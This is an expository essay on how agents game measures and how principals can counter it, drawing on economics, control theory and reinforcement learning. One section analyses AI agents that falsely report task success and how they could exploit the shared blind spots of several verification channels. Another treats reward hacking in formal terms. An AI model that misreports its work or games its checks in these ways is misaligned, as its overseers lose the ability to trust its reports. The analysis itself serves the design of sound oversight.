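A principal can also add information by making a channel more precise. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor that watches a startup's performance reports and can withdraw its money when opportunities arise. A good startup's reports grow at an average rate μ, with random noise of size σ. A bad startup's reports don't grow on average, but the startup can pay to imitate a good one. The investor values reported performance only as evidence of which kind of startup it has funded.

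The precision of the reports is μ/σ. If the investor can seldom withdraw, a bad startup has little reason to imitate a good one heavily, and extremely precise reports expose it almost at once. If the investor can withdraw often, more precision can reduce what the investor learns. The investor learns nothing from reports that are pure noise, and nothing it can use from extremely precise ones, because a bad startup then imitates a good one nearly all the time to avoid quick exposure. The investor therefore learns most at an intermediate precision.

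Extra reports could also take an investor past the most useful level of precision. Sixteen reports with independent noise are equivalent to one report that is four times as precise, if a startup can inflate all sixteen as easily as one. But if each report needs its own deception, imitation also becomes harder, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

Ekmekci and colleagues also find that as both sides become extremely patient, the investor learns nothing useful. The investor can't promise to overlook bad news later, so a bad startup always has a reputation to protect. It inflates its reports most when its reputation is at the level where the investor would withdraw. Expected performance can therefore rise as the investor's confidence falls, and a burst of good results may come shortly before the investor stops funding the startup.

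Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, let the principal choose the test as well. An employer has a new worker on probation and can look for strong performance, which produces passes, or misconduct, which produces fails. A good worker always works hard. A bad one can imitate a good one by paying a cost c per unit of time. Let p be the rate at which a hard worker earns passes and q the rate at which a worker who shirks receives fails. A pass leads to hiring, worth H to the worker, and a fail leads to dismissal, worth F. If remaining on probation is worth V to a bad worker, that worker will shirk only if

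p(H − V) + q(V − F) ≤ c

The left-hand side is the gain from working hard, which raises the chance of passing and lowers the chance of failing. The employer learns from the test only if bad workers shirk, since otherwise both kinds of worker produce the same results. The inequality therefore limits how intensively the employer can usefully test, a limit Cetemen and Dilmé call an information budget.

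The two kinds of test share the budget. Suppose H = 1, F = −1 and c = ½. If V is −½, the employer can test for fails at a rate of up to 1, but for passes at a rate of only ⅓. If V is ½, the limits are reversed. A bad worker with poor prospects has little to lose from failing, so testing for fails gives that worker little reason to imitate.

In equilibrium, an employer that can't commit looks only for passes or only for fails, except at levels of confidence that stay constant while no result arrives. It tests less intensively as probation goes on, and either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake. If imitation is easy and probation is expensive, it doesn't test at all. An employer that can commit keeps the test constant throughout probation, even when it is almost certain what kind of worker it has.

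### What can supply commitment

Publishing a formula can commit a principal to it if the formula is slow or difficult to change. The principal then has to leave useful information unused, which accounts for the 3.1% misallocation in the school example. Publication alone isn't enough, because an agency that publishes its weights but re-estimates them every year from the latest data is still following the process that ended at 0.68.

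Competition can also make it hard to keep to a formula. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that use it fully, and the same applies to colleges and test scores. No single bank or college has much influence on how much people game, so each bears the disadvantage of restraint but gets little of the benefit. They suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening, but their model leaves out what else society might lose from weaker competition.

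An intermediary can commit on the principal's behalf. Ball's example is FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score. According to the 2024 version of his paper, FICO has 90% of the market, and mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, require its score. The lender gives up access to the borrower's individual features, and the arrangement fails if the lender can get them elsewhere and reweight them. The arrangement also needs an intermediary that wants accurate decisions. Ball leaves open whether competing intermediaries could preserve any of the benefit.

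A coarse score, such as pass or fail, also keeps details from the principal, but it can increase the error. Suppose the authority learns only whether each of the four schools reached a reading of 1. School C can reach it by gaming, at a cost of ½. If it does, two of the three schools that pass are good, so the authority estimates each passing school at ⅔ and the failing school at 0. That difference exceeds the cost, so gaming is worthwhile for C. The error is 67% of the error from ignoring the readings, about twice as high as when the uncommitted authority sees the readings.

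The same pass mark works well with commitment. If the authority promises to put passing schools at just under ¾ and failing schools at ¼, C gains less than ½ by passing, so it doesn't game. The error falls to about 25%, lower than under the best linear rule. But a pass now identifies the good schools perfectly, so the authority will be tempted to put them at 1. Ball also constructs a two-level rule that works without commitment and can beat every linear rule when gaming ability varies a great deal. It punishes any agent whose reading isn't exactly one of two values, and he considers it unrealistic.

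Infrequent decisions can take the place of an explicit promise. In the startup model, an investor that can withdraw only occasionally can't react to every report, so a bad startup has less reason to inflate its reports. Ekmekci and colleagues find that this limit sometimes leaves the investor better off, even though it has to keep funding some startups it already wants to abandon.

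## Extra measures as checks on gaming

A principal who lowers a gameable channel's weight, drops the channel, or commits to a rule leaves the agent as free to tamper as before. The principal can also make tampering harder by adding channels. Some reveal tampering even though they carry no information about the goal. Others repeat a reading, so the agent has to falsify several readings at once.

### A channel that records tampering

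Consider again the school with a clean test and a gameable teachers' report on persistence, where each unit of tampering raises the report by 2. Without any check, the report's best weight was 0.2 and the total surplus was 0.6. Now suppose an outside company stores the reports and logs every rating that staff inflate after the deadline, so that the log's reading equals the amount of tampering, t. (This is an illustration, like the original example.)

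The authority gives the report a weight of w and deducts v points for each unit in the log. One more unit of tampering then changes the score by 2w − v, so the school chooses

t = 2w − v

With w = 1 and v = 2, the school gains nothing by tampering. It puts one unit of effort into the syllabus and one into persistence, and the surplus reaches its maximum of 1.0.

The log helps satisfy the span condition even though it doesn't measure how well the school builds persistence. If tampering counts as a third activity that is worth nothing to the principal, the goal is (1, 1, 0), the test is (1, 0, 0), the report is (0, 1, 2) and the log is (0, 0, 1). No combination of the test and the report is proportional to the goal, because any weight on the report also rewards tampering. With the log included, the test plus the report minus twice the log equals the goal.

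This works only if the school can't alter the log. Suppose staff can delete entries. Each unit of effort they spend deleting lowers the log's reading by κ, and h units cost ½h². The reading can't go below zero. The table shows the best the authority can do.

| The log | Weight on the report | Tampering | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| As easy to alter as the report (κ = 2) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
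| Half as easy (κ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One-eighth as easy (κ = ¼) | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Impossible to alter (κ = 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the three middle rows, the school deletes every trace of its tampering, so the log reads zero. The log still helps a little, because deleting the traces takes effort on top of the tampering itself. A heavier penalty on log entries would have no further effect, because no entries remain.

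An empty log is therefore poor evidence that nobody is tampering. If the log is as easy to alter as the report, and the authority trusts the log enough to give the report full weight, the school tampers by 1.6 units and hides all of it. The surplus is then −0.6, far worse than if the authority had ignored the report and the log.

Deducting from the score for every logged change can also discourage teachers from reopening files to correct real mistakes. Random errors in the log make the score riskier, which lowers the best weights for a risk-averse school in the same way that deletions do, with rσ² in place of κ².

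### Several detectors and their shared blind spots

Often no single record reveals all tampering, but several imperfect checks each catch some of it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, analyses this for personal AI agents, which are programs that keep an account and a memory and carry out a continuing stream of tasks for one user. The agent claims success or failure on each task and earns a bonus for success. K channels check each claim, and channel k catches a false one with probability s_k. If the channels make their mistakes independently, the probability that all of them miss a false claim is the product of their miss rates,

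(1 − s_1)(1 − s_2) … (1 − s_K)

Five channels that each catch 40% of false claims would all miss the same false claim only 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. Many weak checks together could therefore catch as many false claims as one strong check.

Su presents the product as a limit on the gaming rate, defined as the share of claimed successes that are false. But the proof shows only that a false claim escapes detection with this probability, which doesn't limit the share of claims that are false. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks and claims success at all of them, so 80% of its claims are false. After five independent checks, the principal accepts all the true claims (20% of the total) and 7.8% of the false ones (6.2% of the total). About 24% of the accepted claims are then false, three times the stated limit of 7.8%. The limit holds for accepted claims if at least half of the agent's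 claims are true, but a principal who knew that would need the checks less.

How many false claims the agent makes depends on the penalty. Let q be the probability that every check misses, G the gain from an undetected false claim, and P the loss from a detected one, compared with admitting failure. A false claim is worth making if

qG > (1 − q)P

With q = 7.8%, a penalty P of 8.4% of the gain is enough to deter a risk-neutral agent. But if the principal only takes back the bonus, P is zero and a false claim is always worth trying. Su assumes that the penalty "at least offsets the gain", which leaves open whether the agent loses anything beyond the bonus.

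The channels probably don't miss independently either. Suppose each channel still catches 40% of false claims, but they all always miss the same 20%, perhaps because they all read a log that the agent writes. Each then catches half of the remaining 80%. The table shows the chance that every channel misses a false claim.

| Channels | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
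| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.1% |

Adding more channels of this kind never brings the figure below 20%. Testing the channels one at a time would give the same 40% in both cases, so the principal has to test them together on known false claims.

Even 20% is too optimistic if the agent can choose which false claims to make. An agent that finds the blind spot can make all its false claims there, where every channel misses them and no penalty deters it. The most useful sixth channel therefore covers the blind spot. A sixth channel that catches 40% of false claims everywhere, independently of the others, lowers the overall miss rate from 22.5% to 13.5%, while one with the usual blind spot lowers it only to 21.3%. Su proposes choosing channels by how much each reduces the logarithm of the miss rate per unit of cost. That rule would rate these two channels equally, because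 it uses only each channel's own catch rate. Su warns, however, that independence fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it, and asks operators to report where it fails.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms, which the formula leaves out. If each of five independent channels wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, at least one channel will flag 22.6% of honest claims. If the principal requires two flags before rejecting a claim, false alarms fall to 2.3%, but the share of false claims accepted rises from 7.8% to 33.7%.

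Su's experiments provide little evidence about the bound. In a simulation of 3,000-task workloads, the full system had a gaming rate of 0.115. Replacing its multi-metric review with a single measure of success raised the rate only to 0.117, and removing verification raised it to 0.137. The review combines success, an audit result, speed and cost, but speed and cost don't reveal whether a claim is false. The simulation also assumes that agents make fewer false claims when verification is stronger. In a separate experiment with 240 runs of real language models on short tasks, at most 1.7% of tasks in any condition ended in a false claim of success, so there were very few false claims to detect.

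### Redundant readings

Voting also works for numbers if we take the median, or middle reading. Suppose five inspectors rate a school whose true quality is 6. Three honest inspectors report 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1, and the school bribes the other two to report 10. The mean is 7.58, but the median is 6.1. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest ratings however extreme the two false ones are. If the school bribes a third inspector, the median jumps to 10. In general, the median of 2s + 1 readings tolerates s corrupted ones.

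Engineers have a general version of this result for control systems, such as power grids, whose sensors an attacker might take over. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) studies linear systems in which an attacker can replace the readings of a fixed set of sensors with any values. A system's state is observable if it can be worked out from the sensors' uncorrupted readings over time. Without noise, a controller can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the state would stay observable after the removal of any 2s sensors.

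The number is 2s rather than s because the controller doesn't know which sensors to distrust. Suppose four sensors measure one quantity and up to two may be corrupted. If two read 6 and two read 10, either pair could be the false one. In general, an attacker who can corrupt s sensors can make two possible states indistinguishable if their readings would differ on at most 2s sensors, by making half of those sensors match one state and half match the other.

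For a goal with several parts, the condition depends on both the number of channels and what each one responds to. Suppose an authority wants to recover a school's effort on the syllabus and on persistence, and one channel may be corrupt. Three readings of the syllabus and one of persistence are not enough, because the persistence reading may be the false one. Measuring each activity separately would take six channels, three for each. Four channels with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) also suffice, since any two of them determine both efforts.

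For example, effort of (1, 1) should produce the readings 1, 1, 2 and 3. If the school falsifies the second so that the readings are 1, 3, 2 and 3, the first, third and fourth are still consistent with (1, 1), but no single effort fits any other three readings. The authority can therefore work out the true effort and which reading was falsified.

This guarantee holds only if s stays within its limit. It protects against an agent that can do anything to a few channels, but not against a school that corrupts all of them at once by coaching staff to give every inspector the right answers.

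Redundant channels can help even when the agent can tamper with all of them, provided it must tamper with each separately. Suppose the authority replaces the single teachers' report with the average of five, each with τ = 2 and its own tampering cost. Each report carries only a fifth of the weight, so the school has less reason to tamper with any of them. The best total weight rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and the total surplus rises from 0.60 to 0.78. If one act of tampering alters all five reports, the surplus stays at 0.60.

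### Secret and random rules

Gaming may be harder for an agent that doesn't know how the principal will score it. Random weights are the easiest to analyse of the ways Manheim describes to withhold a scoring rule. In the linear model, they don't help against a risk-neutral agent. For example, a school that expects the report to get full weight with probability one-fifth, and none otherwise, tampers as much as it would if the weight were certain to be 0.2.

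A risk-averse agent reacts differently, because it can protect itself by spreading its effort. Suppose a school has one unit of staff time to divide between reading and arithmetic, and the burden of teaching reading is lower by 0.1 per unit of time. If both subjects have a known weight of 1, the school puts all its time into reading. Now suppose the authority will toss a coin at the end of the year to give one subject a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 0. The average weights are unchanged, but a school that teaches only reading now risks scoring zero. If the burden of risk is half the variance of its score, the school puts 52.5% of its time into reading and 47.5% into arithmetic, which reduces the burden of risk to only about 0.001.

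*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) develops this idea for an agent that privately knows which of two tasks is easier for it. The paper compares transparent contracts with opaque ones, in which the agent doesn't know in advance which task will carry the larger weight. Opaque contracts lead to more balanced effort but expose the agent to more risk for a given amount of work. They tend to be better when the principal badly needs both tasks and the agent is quite risk-averse and has only a slight preference between the tasks. In the school example, if reading were easier by 2 or more per unit instead of 0.1, the school would put all its time into reading despite the coin.

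The same reasoning supports random audits. Su randomises which claims the system checks and argues that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games. That argument is too strong if the principal audits everything, but a predictable audit of a few claims leaves the agent free to falsify the rest.

Secrecy can help or hurt a principal that only wants to predict, depending on how it sets the rule. Suppose a lender wants to approve good borrowers, whose natural readings are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and reject poor ones, whose natural readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any borrower will raise their reading by up to 0.8 if that secures a loan.

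| Pass mark | Applicants know the mark | Applicants don't know it and don't react |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% of poor borrowers pass | No errors |
| 1.8 | No errors | 80% of good borrowers fail |

A mark of 1.0 works only while it stays secret. If a consultant sells it to half of the applicants, 40% of the poor borrowers pass, and they are the ones who could pay for advice. A mark of 1.8 already allows for gaming, so it works only if good borrowers know that they have to raise their readings. If it is secret, most of them are denied a loan. Even if it is published, 80% of good borrowers must spend effort raising a reading that should already have been good enough, which they would not have to do under a secret mark of 1.0.

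*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites two studies which found that transparency can improve prediction. One, by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, compares secret rules with published rules that account for gaming. The other, by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, found that publishing a rule may make it more accurate even when gaming takes little effort. In the Kenyan phone experiment, however, published strategy-robust rules predicted slightly less well than ordinary rules that participants couldn't see. Whether publishing a rule improves prediction overall depends on the case.

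Secrecy raises concerns besides accuracy. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg point out that lenders, employers and agencies are themselves agents of the public, to varying degrees, and may use secrecy to hide bad or self-serving choices. They mention a CV-screening system at Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. If a firm can keep its rule secret just by claiming that applicants would game it, the public can't tell whether the rule is any good. A secret rule also commits the principal only weakly, because outsiders can't check whether the principal has kept to it.

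Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose different disclosures for different audiences. They argue that a decision maker can publish its error rates, and how its decisions are distributed across social groups, without helping anyone game the rule. Large disparities between groups, or errors mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision maker could rebut. They also think the decision maker can usually disclose the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices.

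In the pass-mark example, publishing the share of good borrowers who are rejected would show the worst cell of the table without revealing the mark. But a lender seldom learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so error rates for rejected applicants may be hard to calculate. These errors are also the easiest to hide when the mark is secret.

### When more criteria are harder to enforce

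Someone has to carry out all of these checks, and that person may be corrupt or have too little time. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in anti-poverty programs. Governments that lack reliable income records often use a proxy means test, which decides who is poor from indicators such as land ownership. The government writes the test, but a local official applies it and may sell benefits to people who don't qualify. Extra indicators can then worsen targeting, because a statistically more accurate test may be harder to enforce.

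An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an inspector has time to check one randomly chosen criterion for each household that receives a benefit. The official can charge an unqualified household a bribe of 1 and pays a fine of 3.5 if the inspector finds a violation. With three criteria, if the household fails one, the inspector finds the violation with probability ⅓. The expected fine is 1.17, so the official refuses the bribe. With a fourth criterion, the probability falls to ¼ and the expected fine to 0.875, so the official accepts. The fourth criterion makes the written rule more accurate, but the official no longer enforces the other three against households that fail only one.

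This is consistent with the argument that a free measure can't hurt, because the fourth criterion isn't free and uses up some of the inspector's limited attention. Adding criteria is harmful when the capacity to check them stays fixed. The government can restore enforcement by dropping the criterion, raising the fine above 4 or paying for more inspections.

In the example, a household that fails two of the four criteria would have to pay a larger bribe, because the official's expected fine is 1.75. *Targeting with Agents* looks for this pattern in original data on rule-breaking and bribery in India, where Below Poverty Line (BPL) cards entitle households to benefits. Less eligible households were less likely to hold a card, and those that got one paid larger bribes. Both effects were weak, however, and officials broke the rules widely. They also did not make up for this by favouring households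 that were poor in ways the official criteria missed. The cards therefore reached the poor much less reliably than the rules required.

These findings show that the official rule had only a small influence on who got a card. They don't show what would happen if India removed some of the indicators. Niehaus and colleagues describe their analysis only as a test of necessary conditions for the trade-off.

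Later evidence suggests that the number of criteria matters less than how easy they are to verify. *The pursuit of simplicity* (Asri, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2022) studied pensions for poor elderly people in seven Indian states, comparing surveys from 2004–05 and 2011–12. Between the surveys, the national government and several states changed their eligibility rules. Some states changed the number of criteria, some changed how easy they were to verify, and some did both. The most prominent reform, in 2007, replaced a vague requirement that applicants be destitute with a requirement that they live in a household with a below-poverty-line (BPL) card.

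Asri and colleagues found that easier verification reduced exclusion errors, in which eligible people don't receive a pension, but that having fewer criteria did not robustly reduce them. Neither change had a significant effect on inclusion errors, in which ineligible people do receive one. This counts against the enforcement argument, because corrupt officials who sell benefits to ineligible people produce inclusion errors. Clearer rules may have helped mainly by letting eligible people prove their case. The study also covers only a few states, and other changes during the same years could have affected the results. For example, the ideology of a state's ruling party mattered.

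Officials may also apply complicated criteria badly because they don't understand them. *Missing the Target* (Fehrler, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a large randomised trial in Bangladesh. Training and data improved local decision makers' knowledge of the selection criteria. But there was only limited evidence that they then chose beneficiaries better, so ignorance of the criteria was evidently not the main obstacle.

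A criterion that is easy to verify can still be a poor measure of the goal. Asri and colleagues warn that better compliance with a criterion reduces poverty only if the criterion reflects poverty. A pension official can check a BPL card in seconds, but another official may have issued it in exchange for a bribe. Basis Point Insight's *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* cites a survey in which 75% of respondents in the state of Karnataka reported paying a bribe for a BPL card. According to the Deccan Herald, the state's revenue minister has said that 73–75% of its population holds BPL cards, while the newspaper puts multidimensional poverty there at 5.67%. The two figures use different definitions of poverty, but the gap is so large that holding a card is weak evidence of being poor.

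## When a measured set can be both informative and safe

Whether a set of measures can be both informative and safe depends on how much safety the principal demands. Three possible standards, from hardest to easiest to meet, are a ranking standard, an effort standard and a no-score standard. Under the ranking standard, a higher score must never go with a worse result. Under the effort standard, the score must lead the agent to divide its effort as the goal requires, without any gaming. Under the no-score standard, the result only has to be better than it would be if the principal scored nothing.

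### A score that never ranks a worse result higher

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the ranking standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the average total reward it earns. Let J_1 be a policy's value under the true goal and J_2 its value under the score. Skalse and colleagues call the goal and the score hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

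J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

A score is hackable if some policy scores higher than another but is worse. Ties in score or in quality don't count, so a score can be unhackable even if some policies of different quality get the same score.

Their example is a robot that can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen of a house whose owner values each room equally. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so the score is safe. A plan with a higher score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, and a lower-scoring plan can at most make up for that by cleaning the kitchen. Scoring all three rooms is also safe, as is scoring none, though scoring none is uninformative.

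Safety also depends on the weights. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the score counts them equally. The score is still safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, even though it is worth only 2.5.

All of this changes once the robot can randomise. Suppose the score counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot rolls a die, cleaning the whole house on a six and otherwise doing nothing. On average it cleans a third of a counted room and half a room in total. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it scores zero but cleans one room. Rolling the die earns a higher score but leaves the owner worse off.

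Skalse and colleagues prove that no other incomplete score would fix this. If the agent's options include all small adjustments to some policy (an open set of policies), a score can meet the ranking standard only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.) A constant score is uninformative, and a score that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to build as a direct measure of the goal. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely randomise, doesn't help, because those sets also contain small adjustments.

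The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between complete plans. Suppose neither the goal nor the score is constant, and the pair is unhackable. Some policy is best by both, and another is worst by both. The agent can toss a biased coin to choose between these two. As the probability of choosing the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy matches one of these mixtures on the score and one on the goal. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, which is a reversal and so contradicts unhackability. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for each policy, which means the score and the goal rank all policies alike. In the robot example, cleaning only the kitchen matches the mixture with probability 0 on the score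 and the one with probability ⅓ on the goal, and the die gives the mixture halfway between them, with probability ⅙.

In the linear model, the same result is a fact about angles. Let s = Σ_j w_j m_j be the direction in which effort raises the score. A small change in effort v changes the score by s·v and the goal by g·v. If s and g point in different directions, the change

v = s/|s| − g/|g|

always raises the score and lowers the goal. Only a score that points exactly along g leaves no such change.

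The angle between s and g determines how common these changes are. If the angle is θ degrees, a fraction θ/180 of all score-raising directions lower the goal. That is one in six at 30 degrees, and one in four for the school test that ignores persistence, which is at 45 degrees to the goal. The number of activities doesn't change this fraction, because only the part of v that lies in the plane of s and g affects the score or the goal.

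But agents don't pick score-raising changes at random. With quadratic costs, a school that starts from no effort moves along s. If the angle between s and g is 30 degrees, this raises the goal 87% as much as an equally long step along g. Rewarding a score can therefore do a lot of good even if the score fails the ranking standard. The ranking theorem shows only that a reversal exists somewhere, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, which needs stronger assumptions, shows where optimisation ends up.

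Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is arguably too strict and that a hackable measure won't necessarily be hacked. They chose it because it is hard to predict which policies a learning program will pass through. But the standard also counts reversals that hardly matter. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would be far better but earn no reward. Nobody expects the robot to do that. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore small reversals or count how many there are.

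### When the agent has only a few options

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for such an agent, there is always an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, provided at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim.

The correction concerns visit counts, which record how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so visit counts correspond to effort in the linear model. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts of the available policies don't all lie on one straight line.

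For example, a robot that can only clean the attic or do nothing has two policies. A score can rank them correctly, reverse them or make them equal. An unhackable score can't reverse them, so it must be either equivalent to the goal or constant. If the robot can also clean the attic and bedroom together, a score that counts only the attic gives the three options 0, 1 and 1, while their true values are 0, 1 and 2. This score is unhackable because it reverses no pair of options, yet it is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal.

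The proof gradually turns the true reward function into its opposite. Along the way, the ranking of some two policies must flip, and they tie just before it does. At the first such tie, no ranking has been reversed, but the reward function no longer ranks the policies exactly as the true one does. If the visit counts all lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment and the reward function is constant.

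A principal can therefore make a score safe by limiting what the agent may do, for instance by letting schools choose between three fixed timetables. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the score. The proof starts from the true goal and a complete list of policies, and a principal who relies on proxies usually has neither. The exception also no longer applies if a school can vary its timetable by a few minutes in any direction.

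### Planning with an imperfect model

Even an agent with a perfect measure of the goal can rank its options wrongly if it misjudges the results of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the ranking standard to AI systems that plan with a world model, a learned estimate of what happens after each action. The world model is exploitable if one policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality.

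The impossibility result also holds for world models. If the agent's options include all small adjustments to some policy, a world model is exploitable unless it gives every policy the same value or ranks policies as reality does. Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because value isn't a linear function of the probabilities in a world model. The new proof compares, at each policy, the direction that raises the true value fastest with the direction that raises the predicted value fastest. If these differ at any policy, some small step from it raises the predicted value and lowers the true one. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings are the same.

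The finite exception doesn't hold in general. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it in only one of two situations. Every world model ranks these policies in the same order, so no unexploitable model can have a different ranking. This disproves the general claim, but the case is harmless because no error in the model could mislead the agent. It doesn't show that exploitation is common when the agent has few options.

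The paper also derives a guarantee for a relaxed standard, which ignores a reversal unless the gap between the policies is larger than ε both in the model and in reality. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of what happens next. No reversal larger than ε is then possible if the agent's planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead it looks) is at most

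½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. To look 101 steps ahead with the same guarantee, the agent needs a model 100 times as accurate. So even a very accurate model may be safe only for short-term planning.

### Undistorted effort

With quadratic costs, the effort standard is not much easier to meet than the ranking standard, even though it concerns only what the agent chooses to do. The agent's effort points in the same direction as the score, so effort is undistorted only if the score points along the goal, which is also what the ranking standard requires.

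Tampering makes this requirement harder to meet. In the tampering model, any weight on a channel with its own tampering action produces some tampering, unless something else in the score cancels it, such as a deduction for recorded tampering. Without something that cancels it, only clean channels can carry weight, and they must satisfy the span condition by themselves. The school with a clean syllabus test and a gameable report on persistence then fails the requirement, because the test alone does not satisfy the span condition.

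With quadratic costs, an agent gives up almost nothing by gaming a little. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, instead give the agent a fixed budget of effort, so any gaming takes effort away from something else. A well-designed score can then eliminate gaming.

In the paper's main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. An hour of studying raises both marks by 2. An hour of cheating on the test raises the test mark by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises the homework mark by 3. If the teacher counts only one mark, the student does best by cheating on it. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total and an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 3, so the student only studies. When marks rise in proportion to effort, studying remains the best choice as long as the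 test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove exactly when a score can induce a chosen kind of effort. If some combination of activities would raise every measure at least as much as an hour of that effort, but in less time, no score that rewards higher readings can induce it. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the measures can. In the classroom, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying to match an hour of studying, so some weighting of the marks can get the student to study. If an hour of cheating or copying raised a mark by 5, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes and use the other 12 to raise the marks further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study.

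A third piece of graded work would solve this problem if studying also raised its mark by 2 and the student had to cheat on it separately. The student would then need 72 minutes of cheating to match an hour of studying. More generally, the teacher needs at least as many separate marks as the ratio of cheating's return to studying's return, which here is 2.5. But no number of marks is enough if one leaked answer key raises all of them. The same applies to a review platform where restaurants can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in. Better food improves both ratings and visits, so the platform may benefit from counting both.

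The condition can also cover several kinds of effort at once. Whether it holds then depends on which activities the teacher wants. The amount wanted of each, the size of the budget and how quickly returns diminish affect only the right weights. The condition assumes that the teacher knows how productive every form of cheating is and that all students are alike, so a grading scheme that keeps most students honest may fail for one who has bought the answers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to pass-or-fail decisions, more general costs and agents who don't fully understand the rule.

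Whether a score can eliminate gaming or only reduce it therefore depends on how much effort the first small act of gaming takes. Copying a single homework answer takes a few seconds, so the quadratic model fits better. Hiring someone to sit an exam takes a lot of effort before it raises the mark at all, so a moderate reward may not tempt anyone to do it.

### Hidden features and causal effects

Kleinberg and Raghavan let the principal decide in advance which activities are desirable. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod's *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) instead judges a rule by the outcomes when people respond to it, including effects on features the decision maker can't see.

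In the paper's example, a car insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving make accidents less costly. Customers who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it. Customers who learn to ride a motorcycle come to understand motorcyclists better but also become more reckless. The table uses the paper's invented numbers, with higher values for safer driving.

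| Feature | Direct effect on safety | Effect of giving it a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 0 | +2 |
| Drives a minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Has a motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 |

Rewarding the licence does harm because the action that produces it has a side effect that outweighs the licence's own safety benefit. Rewarding car ownership helps, although owning a car doesn't itself make anyone safer. Driving a minivan helps predict safety because minivan drivers are safer than average, perhaps because many are parents, but buying one to get a discount doesn't make someone a safer driver.

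The insurer can find the right-hand column by experiment. It gives each of several groups of customers a rule that rewards a different visible feature, then compares each group's accidents with those of a group that faces no rule. The best rule of a given overall size has weights proportional to these effects, which here are 2, 0 and −1. The insurer doesn't need to know what the hidden features are or what actions customers can take. But it must eventually observe the true outcome, and Shavit and colleagues recommend the method mainly where the delay is short. An insurer sees claims fairly quickly, whereas an education authority might wait decades to learn how pupils' lives turned out.

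### Doing better than no score

The no-score standard tolerates gaming if the good that a score does outweighs the harm. So far, tampering has wasted the agent's resources without damaging the goal. But a school that spends lessons rehearsing pupils for a persistence rating also takes teaching time away from them. To account for this, suppose each unit of tampering with channel j destroys d_j units of the goal. (This extends the earlier tampering model and does not come from a published study.)

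The agent responds as before, with effort Σ_j w_j m_j and tampering w_jτ_j. If the principal scores nothing, the agent does nothing and the surplus is zero. With a score, the surplus is

Σ_j w_j (g·m_j − d_jτ_j) − ½|Σ_j w_j m_j|² − ½Σ_j w_j²τ_j²

The first sum is the value of the effort minus the damage from tampering. The other terms are the agent's costs of effort and tampering.

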